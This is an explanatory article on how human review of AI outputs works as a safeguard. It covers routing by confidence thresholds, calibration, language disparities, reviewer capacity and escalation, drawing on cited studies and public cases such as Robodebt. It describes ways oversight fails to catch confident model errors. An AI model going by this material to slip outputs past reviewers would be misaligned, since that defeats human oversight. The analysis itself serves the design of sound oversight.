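# When human review of AI output works as a safeguard: routing, reviewers, evidence and escalation

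## What must happen for human review to stop a wrong answer?

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a drafted letter, a classification or a recommended decision. Benefit offices, lenders, hospitals and advice services use it, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee the systems that the Act treats as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define the wider activity of human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour calls for it. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's signature is not enough by itself.

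A *review requirement* is a rule that a person must examine an AI output before, or soon after, it takes effect. Whether the rule prevents any errors depends on what happens to each wrong answer during the process.

### From draft to release

In an invented case, a woman who receives help with her rent writes to the benefit office that her adult son has moved back in, and asks whether this affects her payments. An AI system drafts a reply saying that it doesn't. The draft is wrong, because this office counts an adult son's income. If the reply goes out, she will keep receiving too much money, and some months later the office will ask for it back.

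The draft has to reach a person before anyone can object to it. *Routing* means the rules that decide which outputs go to review and which reviewer receives each one. Outputs that follow the same route form a *stream*. The office might send letters about changed circumstances to a specialist and release answers to general enquiries automatically. If the software files the woman's message as a general enquiry, the draft goes out without anyone seeing it. Some offices route by *confidence score* instead, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be right, though it may not. The *threshold* is the score or condition at which an output goes to review. The share of outputs that a threshold flags can vary widely. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied one threshold to eight configurations of the same language model and found that it flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs. The European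 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases unprompted, because a system that registers high uncertainty may still have no mechanism for passing the decision to anyone.

If the draft reaches a reviewer, she has to recognise that it is wrong. The error is easy to miss because the letter reads well, the rule about adult children is in another document, and the previous thirty drafts were fine. She could miss it through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. She could also miss it because she lacks the evidence, if the woman's file contains nothing about her son's earnings. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction: detecting errors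 depends on how detectable they are and on the overseer's ability to spot them, and stopping them then depends on whether the available interventions work.

A reviewer can meet that last condition by override or escalation. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI proposed. *Escalation* means passing a case to a reviewer with more skill, time or authority, or holding it until such a person decides. Either could spare the woman her debt, but a note of doubt in the margin would not if the letter still went out. The EDPS describes a system that failed on this condition, among others. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes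 because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Advisers in those offices could recognise an error and still have to leave it uncorrected.

Caddy, an AI tool that Citizens Advice piloted in Britain, uses a tighter arrangement. According to its documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, every drafted answer goes first to a supervisor. The adviser dealing with the client sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. Stanford Law School lists two of the charity's principles for the tool: a supervisor reviews every AI-generated response, and clients always speak to a human. If the system works as documented, stopping a wrong answer depends almost entirely on whether the supervisor notices the mistake.

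### Kinds of review requirement

Caddy's rule is to review everything, which gets harder to keep up as volume grows. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the *review capacity*, the reviewer time available in that period at the depth of examination the task needs. As an invented example, 1,000 drafts a week at six minutes each need 100 hours. A team with 40 hours can read 400 drafts properly, or all 1,000 at under two and a half minutes each. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the trade-off is hard to escape. An organisation that promises to review everything has usually chosen shorter reviews without saying so.

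The alternatives send only some outputs to a reviewer. Review above a threshold selects outputs whose estimated risk is high enough or whose confidence score is low enough. Review by category selects certain kinds of output, such as every refusal or every letter that mentions a debt. It needs no score, but something still has to put each output in the right category. Random sampling selects outputs by chance. It is a weak way to stop errors, since a sample of one in twenty outputs reaches about one error in twenty. However, it is the only one of these selective methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors there are, including errors of kinds that nobody suspected.

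Review on appeal begins only when the affected person objects. Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, criticises this because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

When review happens matters as much as which cases are selected, and the American food-benefit programme SNAP reviews cases both before and after payment. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, describes *preauthorization review*, in which an experienced member of staff checks a caseworker's determination before the household receives any money. A reviewer who finds an error returns the case to the caseworker for correction, which can stop a wrong payment. State administrators also draw a random sample every month of households that already receive benefits, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the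 recipients again. These audits find wrong payments only after they are made, and mainly produce the state's official error rate.

The EDPS considers human oversight most consequential just before an output takes effect, because an operator can still prevent the harm. Review after release can only repair the harm, and how much it can repair depends on the *stakes*, meaning how large and reversible the harm would be if the output were wrong, not how likely the output is to be wrong. An office can waive an overpayment it caused, but it cannot easily undo an eviction. Late review also allows what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people study outputs in bulk over days or weeks and then retrain the system or change the procedure so that later outputs do not repeat the mistake.

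### Multiplying the steps

Three rates describe what happens to wrong answers. *Error coverage* is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer at all. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The *correction rate* is the share of recognised errors that someone in fact blocks or puts right. Then:

**share of errors stopped = error coverage × catch rate × correction rate**

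Each rate is measured only on the errors that the previous step passed on, so the rates can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a reviewer who catches every error she sees still stops none if the outputs containing them never reach her. Three steps that each work 80% of the time together stop 51% of errors.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation has a similar structure. A caseworker makes the first decision, then a language model reads the case file and flags suspected errors for a human reviewer. The main scenario assumes that the model flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers both recognise and correct 80% of the real errors they check. Even if reviewers check every flag, they remove 64% of the detectable errors. Income from a job that the applicant never disclosed leaves no trace in the documents, so the simulation sets the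 chance of a flag at zero for that kind of error. These percentages are assumptions, which Chohlas-Wood varies to see whether the conclusions hold. Nobody has yet measured them for such a system.

A count of errors treats a misspelt name and a wrongful refusal of treatment alike. To get at harm, an organisation has to apply the formula to each stream separately, multiply the result by the harm at issue in that stream, and add up:

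**share of harm stopped = Σ (errors × harm per error × share stopped) ÷ Σ (errors × harm per error)**

In an invented example, an organisation sends out 950 routine outputs and 50 high-stakes ones. Of the routine outputs, 4% are wrong, and each error causes 1 unit of harm. Of the high-stakes outputs, 10% are wrong, and each error causes 100 units. Under plan A, reviewers see every routine output but only one in five of the wrong high-stakes ones, and they catch half of the errors they see. Under plan B, they see only the 50 high-stakes outputs and catch 80% of the errors. Under both plans, every error they catch is corrected.

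| | Routine | High-stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Harm if nobody intervenes | 38 | 500 | 538 |
| Plan A: wrong outputs reaching a reviewer | 38 | 1 | 39 |
| Plan A: errors stopped | 19 | 0.5 | 19.5 (45%) |
| Plan A: harm stopped | 19 | 50 | 69 (13%) |
| Plan B: wrong outputs reaching a reviewer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan B: errors stopped | 0 | 4 | 4 (9%) |
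| Plan B: harm stopped | 0 | 400 | 400 (74%) |

Plan A stops almost five times as many errors as plan B, but plan B stops almost six times as much harm. The organisation using plan A could truthfully report that people review at least 95% of its outputs, even though those outputs account for only about a quarter of the harm.

Plan B's advantage comes partly from its better catch rate. With the catch rate held at 50%, plan B stops 46% of the harm, so a little over half of its advantage comes from coverage alone. The rest depends on the assumption that people who read 50 outputs instead of 950 will read them better. They would have 19 times as long for each, but whether reviewers catch more errors with more time is an empirical question. The conclusion does not depend on the harm ratio being as high as 100 to 1, because plan B stops more harm whenever a high-stakes error is more than about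 five and a half times as bad as a routine one. Reviewing all the outputs, with a catch rate of 50% for routine ones and 80% for high-stakes ones, would stop 78% of the harm, so adding the 950 routine reviews to plan B would increase the share of harm stopped by less than four percentage points.

The formula leaves out the harm that review can do. Reviewers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases. Any such harm must be subtracted from the total.

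The catch rate is hard to determine because ordinary approval records do not contain it. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested AI-drafted letters in two pilots with its advisers. Its paper *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports results for more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and a further 47% needed only an edit of two or three minutes. These results are encouraging about drafting, but they do not show what share of errors the advisers caught. A letter with an overlooked mistake would count as ready to send, and an edit may have fixed the tone rather than an error. One way to measure the catch rate directly is to place *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes, among real cases and record how many of them reviewers find.

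### Where the doubts about human checkers come from

Scepticism about the middle step is older than modern AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave that operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch lose the skills they will need when they take over. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most basic objection was that the human monitor has "an impossible task": if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough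 for the task, the human has no basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

Only some of this applies to the benefit office. Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process in real time, whereas a reviewer gets letters one by one and can, if the schedule allows, stop and check the rulebook. The task is not impossible when a correct answer exists and the reviewer can look it up. The point about the log applies almost unchanged, except that reviewers click "approve" instead of writing down numbers. In the much later paper *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later caused accidents.

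*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The plant had relied on operators to recognise and correct problems without giving them the information to recognise what was wrong.

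Elish chose her cases as cautionary tales, so they cannot show how often this happens, and she also gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had established the fault by the time the story became public.

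Green raises the same worries about public policy, concluding from the research that people cannot reliably do the oversight that policies expect of them. He argues that these policies also do harm, because they give a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto frontline staff. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records and issued debt notices automatically, closely fits this description. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. This leaves room for particular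 arrangements to pass if the evidence supports them.

### What a person can add

The best argument for review is that a person can know things the system does not. Green acknowledges this and cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used an algorithm to help screen child-welfare reports overrode many of its erroneous recommendations. In the food-benefit audits, auditors interview the household again and collect new information, so they can learn of a job that the applicant never mentioned and that no check of the case file alone would reveal. Reviewers who are allowed to phone the applicant also have a chance of catching such errors. In the invented rent case, a single question about the son's earnings could settle the matter. Rules also leave room for discretion, and a person can weigh a hardship that no field on the form records.

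Accountability is a separate reason for human review, and it would hold even if people caught no more errors than software. Somebody should be able to explain a decision to the person it affects, and to answer for it. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. Bainbridge expected human involvement to persist partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without it. But holding a reviewer accountable for a decision is fair only if the reviewer could have changed it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight that amount to the same requirement: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who lacks the first three is in the same position as the operators Elish describes.

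Finally, review lets the affected person challenge the answer. A claimant who appeals brings facts that the office did not have, and often knows better than any reviewer that the answer is wrong. But appeals cover only the errors that people contest. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, error coverage is 10%, and reviewers may still miss some of those errors. Appeals also tend to miss wrong approvals. The woman whose son moved back in received the answer she was hoping for, so she has no reason to question it until the demand for repayment arrives.

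## Which wrong answers reach a reviewer?

Confidence-based routing releases outputs with high confidence scores and sends the rest to a person. It is easy to set up because OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies offer interfaces that return a probability for every permitted answer. But it catches errors only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The strength of this tendency depends on the task, the language and even the wording of the prompt.

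### Where the score comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. If a prompt restricts the answer to one digit, such as 1 for "breaks the rules" and 0 for "does not", software can record the probability of the chosen digit, the gap in probability between the two most likely digits, and how evenly the probability is spread across all the digits. Bachar, Levi and colleagues tested all three measures on content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026).

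An organisation can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which requires no access to token probabilities. However, Bachar and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that these ratings are poorly calibrated and vary with the prompt and the model. The organisation can also ask the same question several times, or in several ways, and send the output to review if the answers differ. Or it can train a second model, on past cases with known answers, to estimate how likely the first model is to be wrong.

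None of these scores directly measures whether an answer is true. In the invented rent case, if the prompt leaves out the office's rule on adult children, the model could give its wrong reply a high probability, state high confidence in it and repeat it on every run.

### Calibration and thresholds

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct, so that nine in ten outputs scored 0.9 are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy across bands of outputs with similar scores, with more weight on bands that contain more outputs.

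Routing requires a score that ranks wrong outputs below right ones, and a well-calibrated score may not do this. If a system is right 70% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the scores which outputs to check. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

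Calibration does matter for choosing the threshold. Suppose a review costs £3 of staff time and a wrong letter costs £60 to put right. If reviewers stop every error they receive, review pays for itself when the chance of error is above 5%, so the threshold is 0.95. If they stop only half, review pays for itself above a 10% chance of error, so the threshold drops to 0.90 and fewer outputs go to review. If the scores are not calibrated, the organisation has to find its threshold by testing on cases with known answers, for example by choosing the lowest threshold that keeps errors among released outputs below 5%.

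Whatever the threshold, the errors that escape are the ones with high scores. Error coverage therefore depends on how many errors remain among the released outputs:

**error coverage = 1 − (share released × error rate among released outputs) ÷ overall error rate**

### One rule, eight configurations

Yorke reports all three quantities for a single task. She had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations old by 2026, sort 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. She then compared its labels with those of human coders. Her default configuration gave the model full topic descriptions, a coding rule and six worked examples. Each of the other seven configurations made a change that another organisation might reasonably have chosen, such as leaving out the examples, adding the historical period, accepting free text, or asking for step-by-step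 reasoning before the answer (*chain-of-thought*).

The configurations were similarly accurate, agreeing with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, and no difference between them was statistically significant. But they gave differing labels on 24.3% of the questions. Yorke's hypothetical review rule would have flagged every output that scored below 0.99, which ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs.

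She does not report error coverage, but it follows from her percentages:

| | Default | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Wrong outputs, of 1,200 | 365 | 378 |
| Outputs flagged for review | 432 (36.0%) | 11 (0.9%) |
| Accuracy among unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Wrong outputs left unflagged | 126 | about 372 |
| Error coverage | about 65% | under 3% |

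Under the default configuration, the score is informative. The flagged 36% of outputs contain nearly two-thirds of the errors, whereas a random 36% would contain about 36% of them. Under chain-of-thought, even if all 11 flagged outputs were wrong, more than 97% of the errors would go out unreviewed. An organisation that switched from the default prompt to chain-of-thought would see accuracy fall by about one percentage point and its review queue almost disappear, and might well mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

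The chain-of-thought scores were close to one for almost every output, right or wrong, possibly because of a measurement fault. The software took the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one selected token. When the model reasons before answering, that token may come before the final label, and the score would then not describe the final answer. This possible fault limits what the experiment shows about the model's confidence, but an organisation that used this score to route outputs to reviewers would miss the same errors whatever caused the high scores.

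An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the human label, which is itself a judgement. In 2006, for example, an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, and the coders filed the question under Law and Crime. Five configurations agreed with the coders and three chose Social Welfare, which is also a fair reading. Yorke observed no reviewers, so her results are evidence about error coverage but not about the catch rate.

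Her data also show how well agreement between configurations works as a routing signal. All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, and on 191 of those the shared label differed from the human one. If the organisation reviewed every question on which the configurations disagreed, it would review 24% of outputs and reach about 48% of the default configuration's errors. It would miss the other 52%, which are the 191 errors that all eight configurations shared. Repeating one prompt finds fewer errors. Only 65 questions changed label across five unchanged runs of the default configuration. Reviewing all 65 would have reached less than a fifth of the errors, assuming that the error rate was about the same in the repeats, which Yorke ran five months later.

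Some of the shared errors are on one topic, Public Lands. The eight configurations each labelled 60 questions on this topic, and 440 of the 480 labels differed from the human coding, mostly with International Affairs or Government Operations chosen instead. All eight agreed on about half of the questions. Only 40 labels matched the human coding, so all eight can have been right on at most five questions. By the coders' standard, they therefore agreed on a wrong label for at least 25 or so.

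### Learning when to send a case to review

An organisation with enough past cases can combine several weak signals. In the system that Bachar and colleagues built, a language model judges whether a post or video breaks a policy and answers with one of four digits, which mean no, yes, not enough evidence, or policy unclear. A second, much simpler model estimates the probability that the answer is right from the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" answers. Those two answers can also be used to send ambiguous videos to a senior reviewer and gaps in the policy to someone who can rewrite it.

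The clearest gain was with GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, where 150 of the 900 test judgements were wrong. The counts of errors sent to review are derived from the published scores. Routing by the gap between the two most likely answers sent 331 judgements to review, including 117 of the errors. The learned model sent 148, including 105 of the errors. It sent reviewers 70% of the errors instead of 78%, but less than half as many judgements overall, and 71% of those were wrong instead of 35%.

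The savings in money are less convincing than they look. Bachar and colleagues report an expected cost of $38 with the learned model, compared with $132 with the older method and $127 for releasing everything without review. But their formula, as printed, counts each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of a missed error and then also subtracts the avoided loss. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error. If each catch is counted once, and the cost of one missed error is the unit, releasing everything costs 150, the learned model about 140 (45 missed errors plus 148 reviews at 0.64), and the older method about 245. The learned model is still much better at routing than the older method, but it saves about 7% compared with no review, rather than the 70% implied by the reported figures. At that price, review saves money only if more than 64% of the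 reviewed outputs are wrong, even if reviewers catch every error.

Results on a set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages were mixed. With the small Google model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the learned router cut the number of reviews from 90 to 20 and the reported cost by 22%. The published scores imply that the number of errors reaching a reviewer also fell, from about 30 of 45 to about 8. A router built to minimise cost will send fewer errors to review when reviews are expensive relative to errors, so the result depends on what the cost of an error includes. Bachar and colleagues estimated that cost from customers lost through undetected errors, and acknowledged that real costs vary with severity. When a benefit office makes an error, the claimant bears most of the cost, which an estimate based on the office's own losses would leave out.

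They also found that chain-of-thought prompting inflated confidence and harmed calibration, and they excluded it from their results. So a measurement fault may not fully explain Yorke's chain-of-thought figures.

### How many errors come with high confidence?

Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) counted confident errors in much newer models. JEV is a cheap commercial service that picks an answer from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. The researchers used it to judge other models' answers, for example by choosing the better of two. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the case to GPT-6, a stronger and far more expensive model. No human reviewer took part, so the experiment tests only the routing.

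On RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary comparisons, JEV gave 1,155 of its 1,500 verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 24 of those were wrong. On the harder JudgeBench, it gave 138 of 350 verdicts with that much confidence, and 9 were wrong. If every verdict below 0.9 had gone to a reviewer, reviewers would have received 79% of JEV's errors on RewardBench and 88% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, they would have had to check 61% of all cases.

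| Routing rule | Outputs sent on | Errors sent on |
|---|---|---|
| Yorke: default configuration, score below 0.99 | 36% | 65% |
| Yorke: chain-of-thought, score below 0.99 | 0.9% | under 3% |
| Yorke: any disagreement among eight configurations | 24% | 48% |
| Bachar and colleagues: GPT-4o mini on text, gap between top two answers | 37% | 78% |
| Bachar and colleagues: GPT-4o mini on text, learned model | 16% | 70% |
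| Li and colleagues: JEV on RewardBench, score below 0.9 | 23% | 79% |
| Li and colleagues: JEV on JudgeBench, score below 0.9 | 61% | 88% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the rows, but each row can be compared with random selection, which would make its two percentages equal.

A more accurate model can release more errors without review. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, 94.3% against JEV's 92.5%, but 53% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 21% of JEV's. With a threshold of 0.9, Gemini would have released about 45 errors and JEV 24. An organisation choosing a model for a routed system should compare error rates above the threshold, which ordinary accuracy tables leave out.

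JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. At confidence between 0.9 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 pairs in which both answers had the same style. Routing failed on general responses with no reference text to check against. JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would help. Two GPT models that Li and colleagues tested on the same responses did about as badly, with even higher confidence.

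Setting a threshold requires labelled cases from the work it will apply to. In simulations, Li and colleagues drew small labelled samples and looked for the most permissive threshold that kept accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. When they relied on the accuracy measured in the sample, the chosen threshold broke that limit on the remaining cases 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels they used. Requiring the pessimistic end of the estimate to stay within the limit cut the failure rate to about 5% with about 100 labels. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it below 1%. Pooling the benchmarks was risky because the easier cases supported a permissive threshold that let errors through on the harder ones. An organisation that uses one threshold for both routine enquiries and benefit refusals runs the same risk.

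The labels have to be right. A member of the research team re-examined 26 factual answers on which JEV and GPT-6 both appeared to be wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the supplied label in 24 of them. Some of Yorke's 191 shared errors may also be the coders' mistakes, but she did not check.

### The same threshold for different groups

The first warnings about unequal effects came from studies of older, smaller models. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared groups within five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts as the threshold rose and the models withheld more answers. Average accuracy improved in all five, but the worst-off group often gained little. In one text task, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In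 a hair-colour task, accuracy fell in the worst group because the model was more likely to be wrong about those photographs when it was more confident.

Jones and colleagues trace this to misleading shortcuts in the training data. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. The worst-off groups had disproportionately many high-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold releases without review. Models trained to be equally accurate across groups showed less of the problem, but this training requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

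Two recent studies tested whether a confidence threshold works equally well across languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same items in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of the English answers released without review were right, then applied it to the other languages. In Tamil, only 90% of the released answers were right. The models released 85% of English answers and 80% of Tamil ones, so about 4% of all English answers and 8% of all Tamil answers were wrong but released.

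In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of inequality in how often requests in different languages are handled automatically. They sent 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial interfaces and set a confidence threshold of 0.9 for automatic handling. One interface, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence scores were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would get an automatic answer. Overall, it handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones.

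Released errors were rare in every language, at most 8.2%. The formula above gives error coverage for gpt-6-luna of about 86% in English and 94% in Swahili. Swahili speakers were so slightly better protected from errors, but 32% of their requests went to a person even though the answer was already right, compared with 22% in English. Yao and colleagues point out that this can mean longer waits. Reviewing correct answers also takes up time that reviewers could spend on wrong ones.

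The two studies probably reached different results because they used different tasks. When Yao and colleagues switched from requests to judging whether one sentence follows from another, up to 29% of released answers were wrong, with the highest share in Urdu. Du and colleagues also found large gaps on that kind of inference, on factual knowledge and on safety judgements. An organisation cannot infer either pattern from a test on a different task. A calibration check may not reveal the problem either. For gpt-6-luna, calibration error in each language was within 1.8 percentage points of the English value, but the share handled automatically was up to 32 points lower than in English.

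The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each language. Du and colleagues did this and raised average accuracy among released answers to 94.7% with 200 labelled items per language and to 94.9% with 500. Guaranteeing an error limit for each language is harder. Yao and colleagues looked for thresholds that gave 90% confidence that no more than 5% of released answers were wrong. With 300 labels per language, they found one in 63% of trials on one interface and 55% on another. On gpt-6-luna, they found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 labels.

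Translating requests into English before scoring them also helped. With gpt-6-luna, it raised the share of Swahili requests handled automatically from 36% to 58%, although the error rate among those requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Machine translation is less suitable for building the test. On one reading test, the models scored 15.3 percentage points lower in Tamil than in English when people had translated the items, but only 6.2 points lower when a language model had. An organisation that checks its Tamil service by machine-translating its English test cases will probably underestimate how much worse the service performs in Tamil.

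### What better routing can fix

Some of these failures have direct remedies. An organisation can set separate thresholds for each kind of work and each language, and retest them whenever the prompt or the model changes, since a change of prompt alone altered Yorke's review load more than fortyfold. Sending an entire category to review works better than any threshold when scores are uninformative, as with JEV on general responses, or when the whole category goes wrong, as with Public Lands. This requires a reliable way to identify the category. The model put most of the Public Lands questions under other topics, so a rule based on its own labels would miss them.

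Routing cannot find confident errors that nobody knows about. Finding them requires checking a random sample of released outputs. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors but made the other 15 itself, so running the two models in sequence cannot correct those 15, whichever goes first. Errors that leave no trace in the file, such as those caused by undisclosed income, usually go undetected too.

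Sending a larger share of wrong answers to reviewers usually means more reviews. To bring released Tamil answers back to 95% accuracy, Du and colleagues had to lower the share released from 80% to 60%, which doubles the number of Tamil cases people must review.

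## Do the reviewers have the time and skill for the cases they receive?

If a service raises its threshold until twice as many Tamil answers go to review, it needs twice as many hours from people who read Tamil. Without those hours, the same reviewers have half as long for each answer, so more errors reach them but they may catch a smaller share.

### Why extra capacity only postpones overload

Naito's capacity condition, V × L ≤ C, covers a single period. Naito also calculates how long an organisation that meets the condition today can go on meeting it. If the number of outputs (V) grows by 20% a year and the review time each one needs (L) grows by 8%, the total load grows by about 30%. Naito assumes that hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity (C) each year, which a load growing by a constant percentage must eventually overtake. If capacity rises once, by a factor of k, and then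 stays level, the increase postpones overload by:

**years gained = ln k ÷ ln(1 + annual growth in load)**

If the caseload grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the caseload by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing growth helps more. If capacity stays constant, reducing growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left before the caseload exceeds capacity.

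The mathematics is simple, but the premises are open to doubt. Naito assumes the growth rates rather than estimating them. The argument covers institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, but one surge is not evidence of compound growth over many years. An organisation that uses AI to draft its own letters can decide how many to draft, and Naito accepts that hiring may keep pace with the caseload where the institution controls it.

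Naito cites research on patent examiners to show what happens when reviewers have less time for each case. Promotions reduce the hours examiners may spend on each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### A team with enough time in the wrong place

A team can have enough time and skill overall but too little for the cases that matter most. In a hypothetical team of ten, each reviewer has 360 minutes a day. Eight are generalists who check routine letters, and two are specialists who check medical denials.

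| | Generalists | Specialists | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Minutes available | 2,880 | 720 | 3,600 |
| Cases | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| Minutes needed per case | 2 | 15 | – |
| Total minutes needed | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Minutes available per case | 4.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Share of capacity needed | 42% | 250% | 83% |

The last column alone suggests that the team has time to spare, but the specialists have 6 minutes for cases that need 15. For this reason, *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of waiting lines in AI-assisted work, treats capacity as the time available from the scarcest group, such as senior reviewers, rather than total headcount.

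The specialists could give every case 6 minutes, or review 48 cases properly and hold the other 72, with another 72 joining them the next day. The better choice depends on how soon a reviewer starts to find errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes and fewer in each further minute. If a 15-minute review catches 80% of errors and enough time would catch them all, their formula implies that a 6-minute review catches 47%. Brief reviews of all 120 cases would then catch 47% of the day's errors, and full reviews of 48 would catch 32%. But if a specialist needs the first five minutes just to read the file, a 6-minute review catches only 15%, and full reviews of fewer cases catch about twice as many errors. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for medical files. Full reviews of fewer cases help only if the organisation holds the unreviewed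 cases instead of releasing them.

Training three of the generalists as specialists would provide exactly the 1,800 minutes needed to review the denials. That is still too little time, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than expected. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, if the mix of cases stays the same, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80% use, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as use approaches 100%. If a fourth generalist were retrained, both groups would be busy 83% of the time.

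If retraining takes too long, the generalists can take over part of the review of each denial. They have 1,680 spare minutes, or 14 for each of the 120 specialist cases. If they could collect the records and check the dates, leaving only the last 5 minutes of each review to a specialist, the two specialists could handle all 120 cases.

### Matching cases to reviewers

Confidence-based routing uses only the model's confidence to decide which cases go to a person. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, also estimates whether a person would do better, and sends each case to the model or reviewer most likely to be right. With no limit on workload, the best reviewer would receive every case that goes to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each reviewer's workload.

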